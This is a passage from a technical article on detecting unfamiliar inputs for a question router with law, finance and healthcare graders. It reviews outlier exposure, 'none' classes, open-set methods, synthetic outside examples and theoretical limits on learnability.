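| Nearest neighbours | Training questions, labels optional | About 38 million | A search |
| ViM | Training questions, labels optional | Up to 590,000 | Matrix multiplication |
| Perplexity | Text from the known domains | A whole language model | A full run of that model |

The 38 million numbers stored for nearest neighbours take up about 150 megabytes at four bytes each, which is modest for a server. However, the stored questions might be sensitive, whereas the other feature-based scores keep only averages and covariances.

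If a system reaches its router through an outside service that returns only probabilities, a developer can compute only the first score in the table. The level of the logits can't be recovered from the probabilities.

These scores are usually fast enough to use. On an image classifier with 1,000 classes, Sun and colleagues measured 7.0 milliseconds per image for the largest probability or energy, 10.3 for a nearest-neighbour search through all roughly 1.2 million training images, and 35.8 for the Mahalanobis distance. Searching a random 1% of the training images took 7.0 milliseconds and detected unfamiliar images about as well as searching all of them.

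## Training a router with a reject class or outside examples

Most of the scores above come from a router trained only on questions from the known domains, so nothing in its training taught it to treat unfamiliar ones differently. Other methods change the training, either by adding outside examples (inputs that belong to none of the known domains) or by reshaping the region that each known class occupies. Among methods that use outside examples, the choice of examples seems to matter more than the choice of method.

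### Outlier exposure

In outlier exposure, the router trains on familiar and outside questions together. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* gives this loss for a classifier with K classes:

L = mean over familiar x of [−log p(y|x)] + λ · mean over outside x′ of [−(1/K) Σ log p(k|x′)]

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which falls as the correct class y gets a higher probability. The second term is lowest when every class gets a probability of 1/K, so it penalises any preference among the known classes on an outside example. The paper sets this penalty's weight, λ, to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, and these values barely affect accuracy on familiar data.

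Suppose the machine-learning question is one of the outside examples. The router gave it probabilities of 0.81, 0.12 and 0.07, which produce a penalty of 1.67. The lowest possible penalty is log 3, or 1.10. The slope of the penalty with respect to each logit is p(k) − 1/3, so a training step lowers the law logit and raises the other two, and the changes sum to zero. Outlier exposure therefore changes the differences between logits but not their overall level. After this training, the largest probability can work as a novelty score.

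The gains on text were large. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. Training it with Wikipedia sentences as outside examples raised its AUROC from 82.7% to 97.7% at detecting text from other sources. For a classifier of film reviews, training with outside examples raised the AUROC from 61.6% to 89.3%.

Some outside examples improved detection much more than others. Familiar images with added noise were useless, because the network memorised the noise pattern. Artificial images from a generative network helped only a little. An image classifier trained with them reached an AUROC of 89.6%, and fine-tuning it on varied real photographs raised this to 97.2%. The variety of the outside examples mattered more than their quantity. The area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of detection, was 78.5% with ten outside classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50.

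### A "none of these" class

A developer can also add a "none" class to the router, label all the outside examples with it, and train as usual. The three-grader router would then have four logits, and softmax could give most of the probability to "none".

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what such a class learns. Let in(x) be how common an input is among the familiar training examples, out(x) how common it is among the outside ones, and q the share of outside examples in training. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the extra class's probability is

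p(none|x) = q · out(x) / [q · out(x) + (1 − q) · in(x)]

The router's "none" probability compares how common a question is among the outside examples with how common it is among the familiar ones, so it doesn't measure unfamiliarity. If outside examples make up half the training data (q = 1/2), a question ten times as common among them as among the familiar examples gets a "none" probability of 0.91. A question a tenth as common gets 0.09, even if almost nothing like it appears in either collection. Changing q changes these probabilities but not the ranking of questions, so if the developer sets the threshold on separate data, q doesn't need to match the real share of outside questions.

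Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a classifier with an extra "none" class on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used a broad collection of web images as outside examples and the "none" probability as the novelty score. The classifier wrongly accepted only 0.05% of new images from the same web collection (these figures are FPR95), but it accepted 72% of images from CIFAR-100, whose classes are different but similar. An ordinary classifier trained without outside examples accepted 60% of the CIFAR-100 images, so the extra class made this kind of near-OOD detection worse.

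Using the largest probability among the known classes lowered the figure to 55%. That probability is high only if the input looks familiar and clearly fits one class. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend this score as the safer choice when the kind of outside input is not known in advance.

For a router, this choice has a cost. The hospital question is certainly familiar but splits evenly between law and finance. Compare it with a doubtful question that has a 50% chance of being an outsider but would otherwise be plainly law. The formulas that Bitterwolf and colleagues derive for perfectly trained classifiers give these values:

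| Question | "None" probability | Largest domain probability, with a "none" class | Largest domain probability, with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital settlement | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Doubtful law question | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Outlier exposure would reject the hospital question first. Only the "none" probability ranks the two questions sensibly, so a router could use it to decide whether to reject a question and use the other probabilities to choose one or two graders.

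*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* found a reject class somewhat less effective than its own outlier exposure loss. But when Bitterwolf and colleagues trained both methods the same way, the results were nearly identical. The average FPR95 over five settings was 19.5% for outlier exposure and between 19.3% and 19.6% for the reject class, depending on the score used. The earlier gap may have come from details of training or scoring.

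### Shaping the space around known classes

Open-set researchers often allow no outside data. One of their leading methods, ARPL (adversarial reciprocal point learning), learns a "reciprocal point" for each class, which represents everything outside that class. For example, the farther an input's features lie from the reciprocal point for law, the more likely the input is to be classified as law. An input that isn't far from any reciprocal point counts as unknown. A variant also generates "confusing samples" during training and teaches the model to place their features equally far from every reciprocal point.

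Other methods draw a boundary around the known examples. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) does this for requests to a dialogue system. Its method draws boundaries around several clusters of familiar requests, rejects requests that fall outside them, and then sorts the rest into types. Lease questions and trust-law questions could each have their own boundary, so a question that fell between them would be rejected.

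Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) tested in *Open-Set Recognition* whether such methods beat a well-trained ordinary classifier. They trained an ordinary classifier and two versions of ARPL on some classes of standard image datasets and held out the other classes as unknowns. Accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC for detecting the unknown ones.

Part of that correlation may come from mixing easy datasets with hard ones. But Vaze and colleagues also compared many network designs on one large dataset, ImageNet. There the correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were dissimilar. Within one family of networks, it was at least 0.99.

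Vaze and colleagues then improved the ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied distortions of the training images and slightly softened labels. On the hardest of the six standard benchmarks, which has 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, its AUROC rose from the published 57.7% to 82.7%. Using the largest logit as the score instead of the largest probability raised it to 83.0%. On another benchmark, the same change raised AUROC from 90.1% to 93.6%. They attribute these gains to the shorter feature vectors of unknown classes, a difference that softmax mostly removes.

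This simple detector beat the best published results by an average of 0.7 points across the six benchmarks. ARPL with confusing samples also improved when Vaze and colleagues gave it the better training, and the two methods then differed by only 0.03 points on average. Much of the apparent progress in open-set methods could therefore have come from better general training.

Vaze and colleagues offer a partial explanation. A more accurate classifier tends to have better-calibrated confidence, meaning it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Low confidence might then indicate an unknown class. But calibration applies only to inputs with one of the known labels, so it doesn't guarantee how a classifier of dogs, frogs and birds will treat a raccoon.

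They also objected to the benchmarks. A classifier trained on aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks might reject pictures of bees and babies because their colour or texture differs, without recognising a new category. Their Semantic Shift Benchmark uses bird species, car models and aircraft types, along with ImageNet. It grades the unknown classes by how much they resemble the known ones, using features such as bill shape for the birds.

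On birds, the largest logit had an AUROC of 88.3% for the easier unknown species and 79.3% for the harder ones. ARPL scored 83.5% and 75.5%, but did slightly better than the largest logit on ImageNet. The similarity of the unknown classes to the known ones mattered much more than their number. On ImageNet, harder classes lowered both methods' scores by 5 to 6 points, while going from 1,000 randomly chosen unknown classes to 10,000 lowered them by only about 0.6. For the three graders, a few subjects that resemble law are probably a bigger problem than many that don't.

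### Why outlier exposure struggled at scale

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* tested out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods on open-set recognition benchmarks, and vice versa. Methods that did well in one setting usually did well in the other. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and the largest probability as the score, outlier exposure had an average AUROC of 98.6% on six OOD datasets, against 93.4% for ordinary training and 93.1% for ARPL with confusing samples. On four open-set tasks, outlier exposure averaged 93.2%, ordinary training 88.9% and ARPL with confusing samples 91.3%.

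The order changed on large benchmarks, which combined the Semantic Shift Benchmark with two sets of distorted or artistic versions of familiar images. Using the largest logit, ordinary training averaged 82.7% over ten tests, and ARPL with confusing samples averaged 80.3%. Outlier exposure averaged about 79% with photographs of places as outside examples and about 74% with a general collection of web photographs. (These two averages come from the individual results. The paper prints slightly lower ones, 78.9% and 71.5%.)

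The paper attributes outlier exposure's advantage on the small benchmarks to the close resemblance between its outside examples and the test outliers. The researchers looked up the training images nearest to those outliers and found them among the outside examples. On the large benchmarks, the nearest training images were often not outside examples. Across different outside collections, detection got worse as the distance between the collection and the test outliers grew.

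Outlier exposure also did worse on the small benchmarks when the general web photographs replaced the usual 300,000 random images, which supports this account. On the large benchmarks, though, outlier exposure with photographs of places beat ordinary training on ImageNet's easy and hard unknown classes, by 2.1 and 0.5 points, but did worse on birds, cars and aircraft.

### Generating outside examples

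If outside examples have to resemble the outside inputs the router will receive to be useful, a developer might try to generate them. One method that takes little computation is to mix the features of two known classes. In *DROID*, Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) take feature vectors h(a) and h(b) from different types of request, form θh(b) + (1 − θ)h(a) with a random θ between 0 and 1, and label the result "none". They add about as many real questions from an open-domain collection.

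In the earlier example with two features, the machine-learning question lay halfway between law and finance. Mixing those two domains would produce artificial outside examples at that point, which would help the router learn to reject the question. But a question that belongs to both domains, such as the hospital question, could also lie there, and this training would teach the router to reject it too.

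Image researchers now generate whole pictures. In *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gradually replace the main object in a familiar picture with something from its background, such as turning a panda into bamboo. The new picture keeps the original's style and setting but no longer belongs to its category. In *BOOD*, Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025) push the features of familiar images just across a class boundary and turn them back into pictures. Their average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 10.7%, compared with 40.3% for the best earlier method.

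Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on text in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*. They had a large language model write outside examples, then trained a smaller model to label online comments as toxic, non-toxic or "none". The table compares its FPR95 on real outside texts with that of the best of four scores computed from a classifier trained only on comments.

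| Outside texts | Best score without outside examples | Trained on synthetic examples | Trained on real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Programming problems | 80.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Film reviews | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Statements from another toxicity dataset | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |

Abbas and colleagues wrote a separate synthetic set for each kind of outside text, so the detector's training gave it some advance information about the test. One experiment partly addresses this concern: a detector trained on synthetic mathematics problems and toxic statements, but no programming problems, still rejected the programming problems perfectly. Outside text closely related to the familiar data was much harder to detect. When the familiar data covered one category of harmful conversation and the outside text came from other categories, FPR95 was 56% and 66%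 in two tests.

Abbas and colleagues also tried the method on an evaluator. They took a reward model that picked the better response 98% of the time on chat but only 58% on reasoning tasks, and added a small yes/no layer to separate the two kinds of input. Trained on synthetic examples, the layer classified 94.8% of inputs correctly, compared with 95.2% when trained on real ones. In this test, an input counted as "outside" if it was of a kind the reward model judged badly, whether or not its subject was unfamiliar.

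Results on real users' questions are less impressive. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built an off-topic filter for a bank's cash-management chatbot from 250 real on-topic queries and 250 synthetic off-topic ones. One language model wrote the synthetic queries, and another tried to tell them from real ones. The second model's reasons then guided changes to the first model's instructions.

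On 200 real queries, 46 of them off-topic, the filter was right 76% of the time. Accepting every query would have scored 77%. Macro F1 is more informative here because it gives on-topic and off-topic queries equal weight, so ignoring the off-topic ones lowers the score a lot. The filter scored 0.66, against about 0.44 for accepting everything. A filter trained on synthetic queries from a single unrefined prompt scored 0.45, so its training had barely helped it detect real off-topic queries.

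A likely reason is that all the off-topic training queries were synthetic and all the on-topic ones were real. A classifier can separate such data by the style of machine-written text, without learning what is on topic. Making the synthetic queries more like real ones makes this harder. Real outside examples can create a similar problem, and *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that detectors tend to overfit to style differences between datasets.

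### Choosing outside examples for the three graders

The best source of outside examples for the three-grader router is probably its own traffic. Real questions that no grader should judge have the style and length of the router's usual input, and they show what kinds of outside questions it receives. Before launch there may be no such questions, so the developer has to collect or generate some.

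The collection should cover many subjects and include plenty of examples that resemble the known domains. A router trained only on chess puzzles as outside examples would learn little about rejecting machine-learning questions full of legal-sounding words like "penalty" and "violating". A developer could ask a language model to rewrite law questions so that they keep the legal vocabulary but change the subject, much as Li, Jiang and colleagues turn the panda into bamboo. The developer should use a separate prompt to request distant subjects, because *Vision Also You Need* (2026) found that a model shown familiar images proposed outsiders too similar to them and missed the distant ones.

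The outside and familiar questions should differ only in subject. If the outside examples are all tidy textbook questions, the router may learn to accept anything untidy, and if the familiar ones are all tidy, it may reject the slangy lease question. Both sets therefore need slang, typing errors, and long and short questions. The developer should remove any law, finance or healthcare questions from a general collection before labelling it "none", and keep questions like the hospital one in the familiar set.

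A language-model router can learn to answer "none" without training on questions from outside its known domains. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) gives the model a familiar request with only wrong labels to choose from, and trains it to answer "out of scope". For example, a question about a lease could be paired with only the labels "finance" and "healthcare". This teaches the model to check whether a label fits, but every training request still comes from a known domain.

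If the router already works well, adding a separate yes/no detector may be better than retraining the router with a fourth class. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, a separate detector had an FPR95 of 8.1% on film reviews, compared with 10.2% for the combined model. The separate detector also left the original classifier's accuracy at 92.0%, whereas the combined model lowered it to 90.0%. The developer should then test the detector on whole subjects missing from its training data. Success on new chess questions gives little reason to expect a detector trained on chess and cookery to catch the machine-learning question.

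## Why familiar data alone cannot fully define the unfamiliar

A router trained only on law, finance and healthcare questions has no direct evidence about what else people might ask. A detector should identify inputs that came from a different source, but the novelty scores described above measure related quantities instead. Scores based on logits measure how unsure a classifier is about which known label to assign, and scores based on features measure how far an input's features lie from those seen in training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that this substitution is a basic mistake and that no better score will fix it.

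A classifier trained only to separate cars from trucks may confidently label a dog "truck" because the dog happens to share the features that separate trucks from cars. Its training did not require it to learn how dogs differ from trucks. The experiments support this argument fairly well for classifiers trained on narrow data, and less well for models with broad pretraining.

### Features that training had no reason to produce

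Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then tried to separate these images from pictures of dogs using the Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely above chance, because the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats'. A classifier can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning much about how cats differ from dogs. Similarly, legal-sounding words might be enough to distinguish law questions from finance and healthcare questions, but not from machine learning questions.

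How much error of this kind remains in larger classifiers? To estimate it, Li and colleagues took four classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and built an "oracle" for each set of unfamiliar images. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, then tested on new images from the same two sources. A real detector never gets to see the unfamiliar images in advance, so they treat the oracle's AUROC as the ceiling for any score computed from those features. On difficult sets such as ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects from outside the 1,000 classes, even the oracle made errors. (The ceiling is approximate. A linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, and a curved one might do better.)

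Ordinary detectors fell well short of this ceiling, mostly because they gave weight to irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space, chosen with the help of the unfamiliar images, raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. This closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle for two of the four classifiers. The features contained the necessary information, but familiar data alone didn't show which directions mattered.

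The useful directions also depended on what the detector had to catch. The 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and wildlife photographs significantly worse. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to discount irrelevant directions using only familiar data, but on those same two classifiers they gave negligible gains or did slightly worse. Similarly, in the earlier example with two features, ignoring style let the router accept the slangy lease question but also made the chess puzzle look familiar.

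### Uncertainty about the label

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct. Li and colleagues found that classifiers were much less certain about these photographs than about other familiar ones. Logit-based scores barely separated them from ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of about 60%. These photographs resemble the hospital question, which is familiar but fits two domains. The classifiers made the opposite error with pictures of striped textures. They were as confident about these as about familiar images, and every logit-based score did about as well as chance.

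Across 14 image models and three sets of unfamiliar images, detectors using the largest probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, meaning they accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar images at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar ones. Detectors using the largest logit, the energy or the entropy (how evenly the probability is spread) also averaged over 60%.

The paper also tests a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The model was right 96.3% of the time on familiar data. On sentence pairs drawn from image captions, the four logit-based scores had an FPR95 between 95.0% and 95.7%, about what random scores would give. On pairs made from questions and Wikipedia sentences, their FPR95 was between 82.6% and 88.4%.

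The first of these results is weaker evidence than it looks. The caption pairs have the same three labels as the training data, so they are a covariate shift, and a system that accepts them may well judge them correctly. The Wikipedia pairs are a better test because they pose a different task, which is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. The scores did only slightly better than chance on those pairs.

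A common proposal is to measure a different kind of uncertainty, called epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having limited data. Developers can estimate it by training several models on the same data and checking how much they disagree. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulates, while the number of unfamiliar inputs stays the same. They confirmed this with a small model that sorted airplanes, dogs and trucks and kept a range of plausible values for its final layer. With more training data, the range narrowed and detection got worse. The objection may not fully apply to large networks. Many different networks can fit the same familiar data and still disagree about inputs far from it, and more familiar data wouldn't necessarily remove that disagreement.

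### What outside examples do and don't fix

Adding a "none" class at least trains the classifier to judge whether an input belongs to any known class. Li and colleagues tested how far such a class generalises by training a classifier on two known classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "none". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Any developer would use far more than two outside classes, so this result is weak evidence of how well a broad collection would work. The direction of the error does fit Bitterwolf and colleagues' account of what such a class learns.

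Outlier exposure had a different drawback. Li and colleagues used it to train a CIFAR-10 classifier, with photographs of other classes as outside examples. Detection improved on most sets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits. However, the classifier became less accurate on familiar images, and its accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift, such as blurred or noisy pictures, fell by more than 10%. Training a model to have low confidence on a wide range of inputs can also lower its confidence on unusual versions of familiar ones. With the three graders, this could send the slangy lease question to the wrong one.

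### Why a better density model can be a worse detector

If classifiers are the wrong tool, a developer could turn to a generative model and flag inputs with a low p(x|ID), the probability of an input x among familiar inputs (for continuous data, a probability density). But the quantity that matters is p(OOD|x), the probability that an input is unfamiliar given what it looks like. By Bayes' rule,

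p(OOD|x) = π p(x|OOD) / [π p(x|OOD) + (1 − π) p(x|ID)]

where π is the share of inputs that come from outside. This has the same form as the probability learned by a "none" class, except that the developer's chosen outside examples have become the real ones. Familiar data can supply p(x|ID), but it can't supply p(x|OOD) or π.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with two normal distributions. Familiar inputs are numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and outside inputs have mean 2 and variance 1. Dividing one density by the other gives

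p(x|OOD) / p(x|ID) = exp(2x − 2)

The inputs 1.5 and −1.5 are equally far from 0, so a perfect model of the familiar data gives them the same density. But the ratio of outside density to familiar density is 2.72 at 1.5 and 0.0067 at −1.5. If the two sources are equally common, 1.5 is probably an outside input and −1.5 is almost certainly a familiar one.

Now suppose the developer models the familiar data as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Setting μ to 0 describes the data perfectly and gives an AUROC of about 85.5%, the probability that a random outside number is farther from 0 than a random familiar one. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the model fits the data increasingly badly, but the AUROC rises to about 92.1%, the highest any detector can achieve here. That is the probability that the outside number is the larger of the two.

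This example is weaker evidence against density models than it first appears. If the outside numbers had mean −2 instead, the absurd model's AUROC would be 7.9%, far worse than chance, while the accurate model's would still be 85.5%. A developer who doesn't know which side the outsiders lie on should prefer the accurate model. The example still shows that the best detector depends on the outsiders, so improving the model of familiar data may not improve detection.

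With real images too, a model that fits familiar data better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance with the identity matrix, which turns the score into ordinary straight-line distance. As they did so, the normal distributions behind the score fitted familiar images less well, but the score became better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images. Li and colleagues also trained generative models of different sizes on photographs of faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The models that fitted the faces worst were poor detectors, but past a certain point a better fit made detection worse. A modern diffusion model trained on ImageNet was very poor at detecting textures. It could often reconstruct them accurately from noisy versions, although it had never trained on them.

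Researchers disagree about the cause of such failures. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute them to poor density estimates. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that even a perfect estimate does not guarantee detection, because a density depends on the scale used to describe the data. Both could be right, since a model can estimate the density badly and also be unsuited to detecting unfamiliar inputs.

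Le Lan and Dinh show that which inputs look strange can depend on how the inputs are represented. Suppose familiar inputs lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so 0.1 looks stranger. If we record the cube of each number instead, no information is lost, but the new density is the old one divided by the slope of the cube, which gives 2x/(3x²). This is 6.67 for x = 0.1 and 0.74 for x = 0.9, so 0.9 looks stranger. The ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x|ID) wouldn't change, because both densities are divided by the same slope.

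The argument concerns continuous data, so it applies to densities of a router's features but not directly to the perplexity of a text, which is calculated from the probabilities of separate tokens. Text has a related problem, though. Li and colleagues describe a familiar dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that captures the frequency of every breed could make each dog look about 100 times stranger than each cat, because the dogs are divided more finely. If the aim is to detect other animals, the model should ignore breeds, but it can't learn this from the familiar data, so somebody has to decide which differences count.

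### What a narrow classifier forgets

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, identify a case where classifiers discard the information a detector needs. They study datasets in which every image is of one broad kind, such as X-rays or satellite photographs. (They call each kind a "domain", a broader use of the word than the router's domains of law, finance and healthcare.) If all the training images are X-rays, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help a classifier tell one disease from another, so the classifier discards that information, even though it would be very useful for rejecting a photograph of a street.

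Their theorem divides an input into two independent parts: x_y, which determines the class within the training data, and x_d, which identifies the broad kind of image. The network turns the input into a representation z, and idealised training minimises

I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

Here y is the class label, β sets the balance between the two terms, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalises keeping information about the input, and the second rewards keeping information about the label. Since x_d reveals nothing about the label in training, keeping it increases the penalty without increasing the reward. The best representation that still determines the label therefore has I(x_d; z) = 0, so it contains no information about what kind of image it came from.

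Real networks don't compress their inputs this completely, so Yang and colleagues tested how much the networks lose in practice. In each of 11 datasets, including colon tissue, food, playing cards and yoga poses, they held out a third of the classes as unfamiliar. They also tested images of entirely different kinds. The table gives average FPR95 over ten of the datasets, because they excluded rocks as an outlier. The fine-tuned network in the table had broad pretraining before it was trained on each narrow dataset.

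| Detector | New classes of the same kind | Other kinds of image |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability, fine-tuned network | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned network | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned network | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbours, separate pretrained network | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Pretrained filter, then nearest neighbours in fine-tuned network | 64.3% | 2.5% |

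The largest probability could fail badly on other kinds of image. With colon tissue as the familiar data, its FPR95 was 38.2% on handwritten digits and 96.1% on textures. Features from a separate network with broad pretraining and no fine-tuning reduced both figures to 0.0%. However, that network was much worse at recognising new classes of the same kind of image, because its training had not focused on differences such as those between types of colon tissue.

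The Mahalanobis row suggests that collapse was only partial. It comes from the same fine-tuned network as the first row, but its FPR95 on other kinds of image is less than half the first row's. The features must have retained some information about the kind of image that the largest probability didn't reflect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't measure the mutual information directly.

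Their remedy, in the last row, uses both networks. The first stage rejects an image if the distance to its 50th-nearest training example in the pretrained features is larger than for 99% of training images. The second stage checks the remaining images with the fine-tuned features. The first stage alone wrongly rejects about 1% of familiar images, and strange training examples can make its threshold too loose. The rock dataset included a picture of a marble countertop and other oddities, and the two-stage detector still accepted 52.5% of other kinds of image there. Setting the first threshold at 98% cut this to 27.9%.

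The three-grader router could have the same weakness. If all its training inputs are requests for advice, nothing in training requires it to represent that shared feature, and it might send a poem or a block of code to the law grader. A filter built on a general-purpose embedding would probably catch both, but it would be less reliable on the machine-learning question, which is also a request for advice and uses legal words.

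### What can be learned in theory

Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without some assumption about which outside inputs matter. Without one, the outside inputs could be concentrated wherever the detector rates inputs as most familiar. A better method might avoid the particular failures described above, but it would still be subject to this limit.

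Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), worked out which assumptions are enough to make detection learnable. In their setup, an algorithm is trained only on familiar examples and then tested on a mixture of familiar and outside inputs. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm, given enough examples, can get as close as desired to the lowest error its classifiers allow, for every permitted combination of familiar and outside sources. If every combination is permitted, detection isn't learnable for any useful set of classifiers.

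One obstacle is overlap, meaning that the same input can come from either source. Suppose 20% of familiar questions and 20% of outside ones are a bare "What does this term mean?" If outside questions make up a tenth of the traffic, accepting this question causes errors on 2% of all inputs and rejecting it causes errors on 18%. If they make up nine tenths, the figures swap. The right choice depends on π, and the familiar examples contain no information about π. In general, Fang and colleagues show that detection can be learnable only if

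lowest overall error = (1 − π) × lowest error on familiar inputs + π × lowest error on outside inputs

for every value of π. Accepting everything makes no detection errors on familiar inputs, and rejecting everything makes none on outside inputs, so the right-hand side can be zero. With overlap, no single classifier achieves both.

Fang and colleagues prove that even when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap, detection remains unlearnable for a broad range of classifiers of limited flexibility, including fixed-size neural networks when there are infinitely many possible inputs. In a later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues prove similar results for AUROC, which doesn't depend on π. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

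Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, remove the restriction on flexibility and still find that separate sources aren't enough. Any finite set of familiar examples fits infinitely many combinations of sources, including some where outside inputs lie between the examples. They show that no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below π(1 − π), where π is the share of inputs that come from outside. If that share is a tenth, the bound is 9%, only one percentage point below the error from accepting every input.

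They also distinguish two kinds of success. In the stronger kind, a developer can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough. In the weaker kind, some finite number is enough, but it depends on the unknown distribution of the familiar data, and no single limit holds for every distribution.

| Assumption, besides no overlap | Weaker kind | Stronger kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
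| A known minimum gap between familiar and outside inputs | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| The density of familiar (or of outside) inputs changes gradually, within known limits | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| The familiar region is convex, with no holes or dents | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The familiar region is convex and its inputs have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

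A simple algorithm works for the second row. Suppose law questions lie between 0 and 1 on a line, and every outside question is more than 0.2 away from any law question. A router with training examples at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 can accept everything within 0.2 of any example without accepting an outside question. However, it wrongly rejects law questions between 0.6 and 0.7 until it gets a training example near them. Nearest-neighbour detectors work in much the same way, and Fang and colleagues note that such a detector succeeds under similar conditions.

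A text router with a maximum input length has only finitely many possible inputs, and in that case detection is learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. This guarantee has little practical use, because a router could satisfy it by memorising every familiar question it might ever receive. It is more useful to assume a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but the gap has to exist in the features the router uses. If those features place the machine-learning question among the law questions, there is no gap, even if a person would consider the two subjects clearly different.

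### Why detectors can still be useful

The theorems describe the worst case, which is rare in real traffic. People ask an advice service about jobs, pets and software, and unless someone is trying to deceive the router, they don't choose questions to target its weaknesses. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data has helpful properties, such as gaps between categories. A developer can also get some evidence about p(x|OOD) and π from past traffic.

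Broad pretraining helps too, partly because it supplies information that the familiar data lacks. Li and colleagues accept that it generally improves detection. When they tested the largest logit on ImageNet-OOD, FPR95 was 84.6% for a small classifier and 44.8% for a very large model with internet-scale pretraining. But even with the large model's features, the oracle fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC. They also found that detection improved suddenly in models that had in effect already seen the outsiders, because their pretraining included the collection from which ImageNet-OOD was taken.

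More recent results are more encouraging. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports strong detection on small image benchmarks using features from DINOv3, a family of pretrained vision models. A plain Mahalanobis detector, fitted without class labels, matched or slightly beat a more elaborate one. The choice of pretrained model still needs testing. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compared many such models and found that even when one model's classification accuracy was more than 10% higher than another's, its detection wasn't reliably better. This qualifies the close link between accuracy and detection that Vaze and colleagues found within one family of networks.

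An imperfect detector can also be worth having. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions belong to none of the three domains, and the detector has an FPR95 of 65%, about the average that Li and colleagues measured for the largest probability. At that threshold, it flags 35 of the 100 outside questions and 45 of the 900 familiar ones. Without it, all 100 outside questions would go to an unfit grader. The detector is worthwhile if a second look at 80 questions takes little effort and a confident wrong score does serious harm, as long as nobody assumes that every question it accepts is familiar, since those still include the other 65 outside questions.

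## What image benchmarks show about detector failures

The average FPR95 of about 65% in that calculation came from particular sets of test images, and other images would have given a very different figure. Most published comparisons of detectors use images because researchers can easily download large labelled collections and classifiers already trained on them. The labels show which pictures belong to a new category. Text routers need their own tests, but the image results show how much a detector's apparent quality depends on the test.

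### How a benchmark is built

Testers start with a classifier and the dataset it was trained on. They hold back some familiar images, add images from other datasets whose categories don't overlap with the known ones, and measure how well each novelty score separates the two groups. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no consistent choice of test sets across more than 100 recent papers, and standardised the procedure for about 40 methods in *OpenOOD v1.5*.

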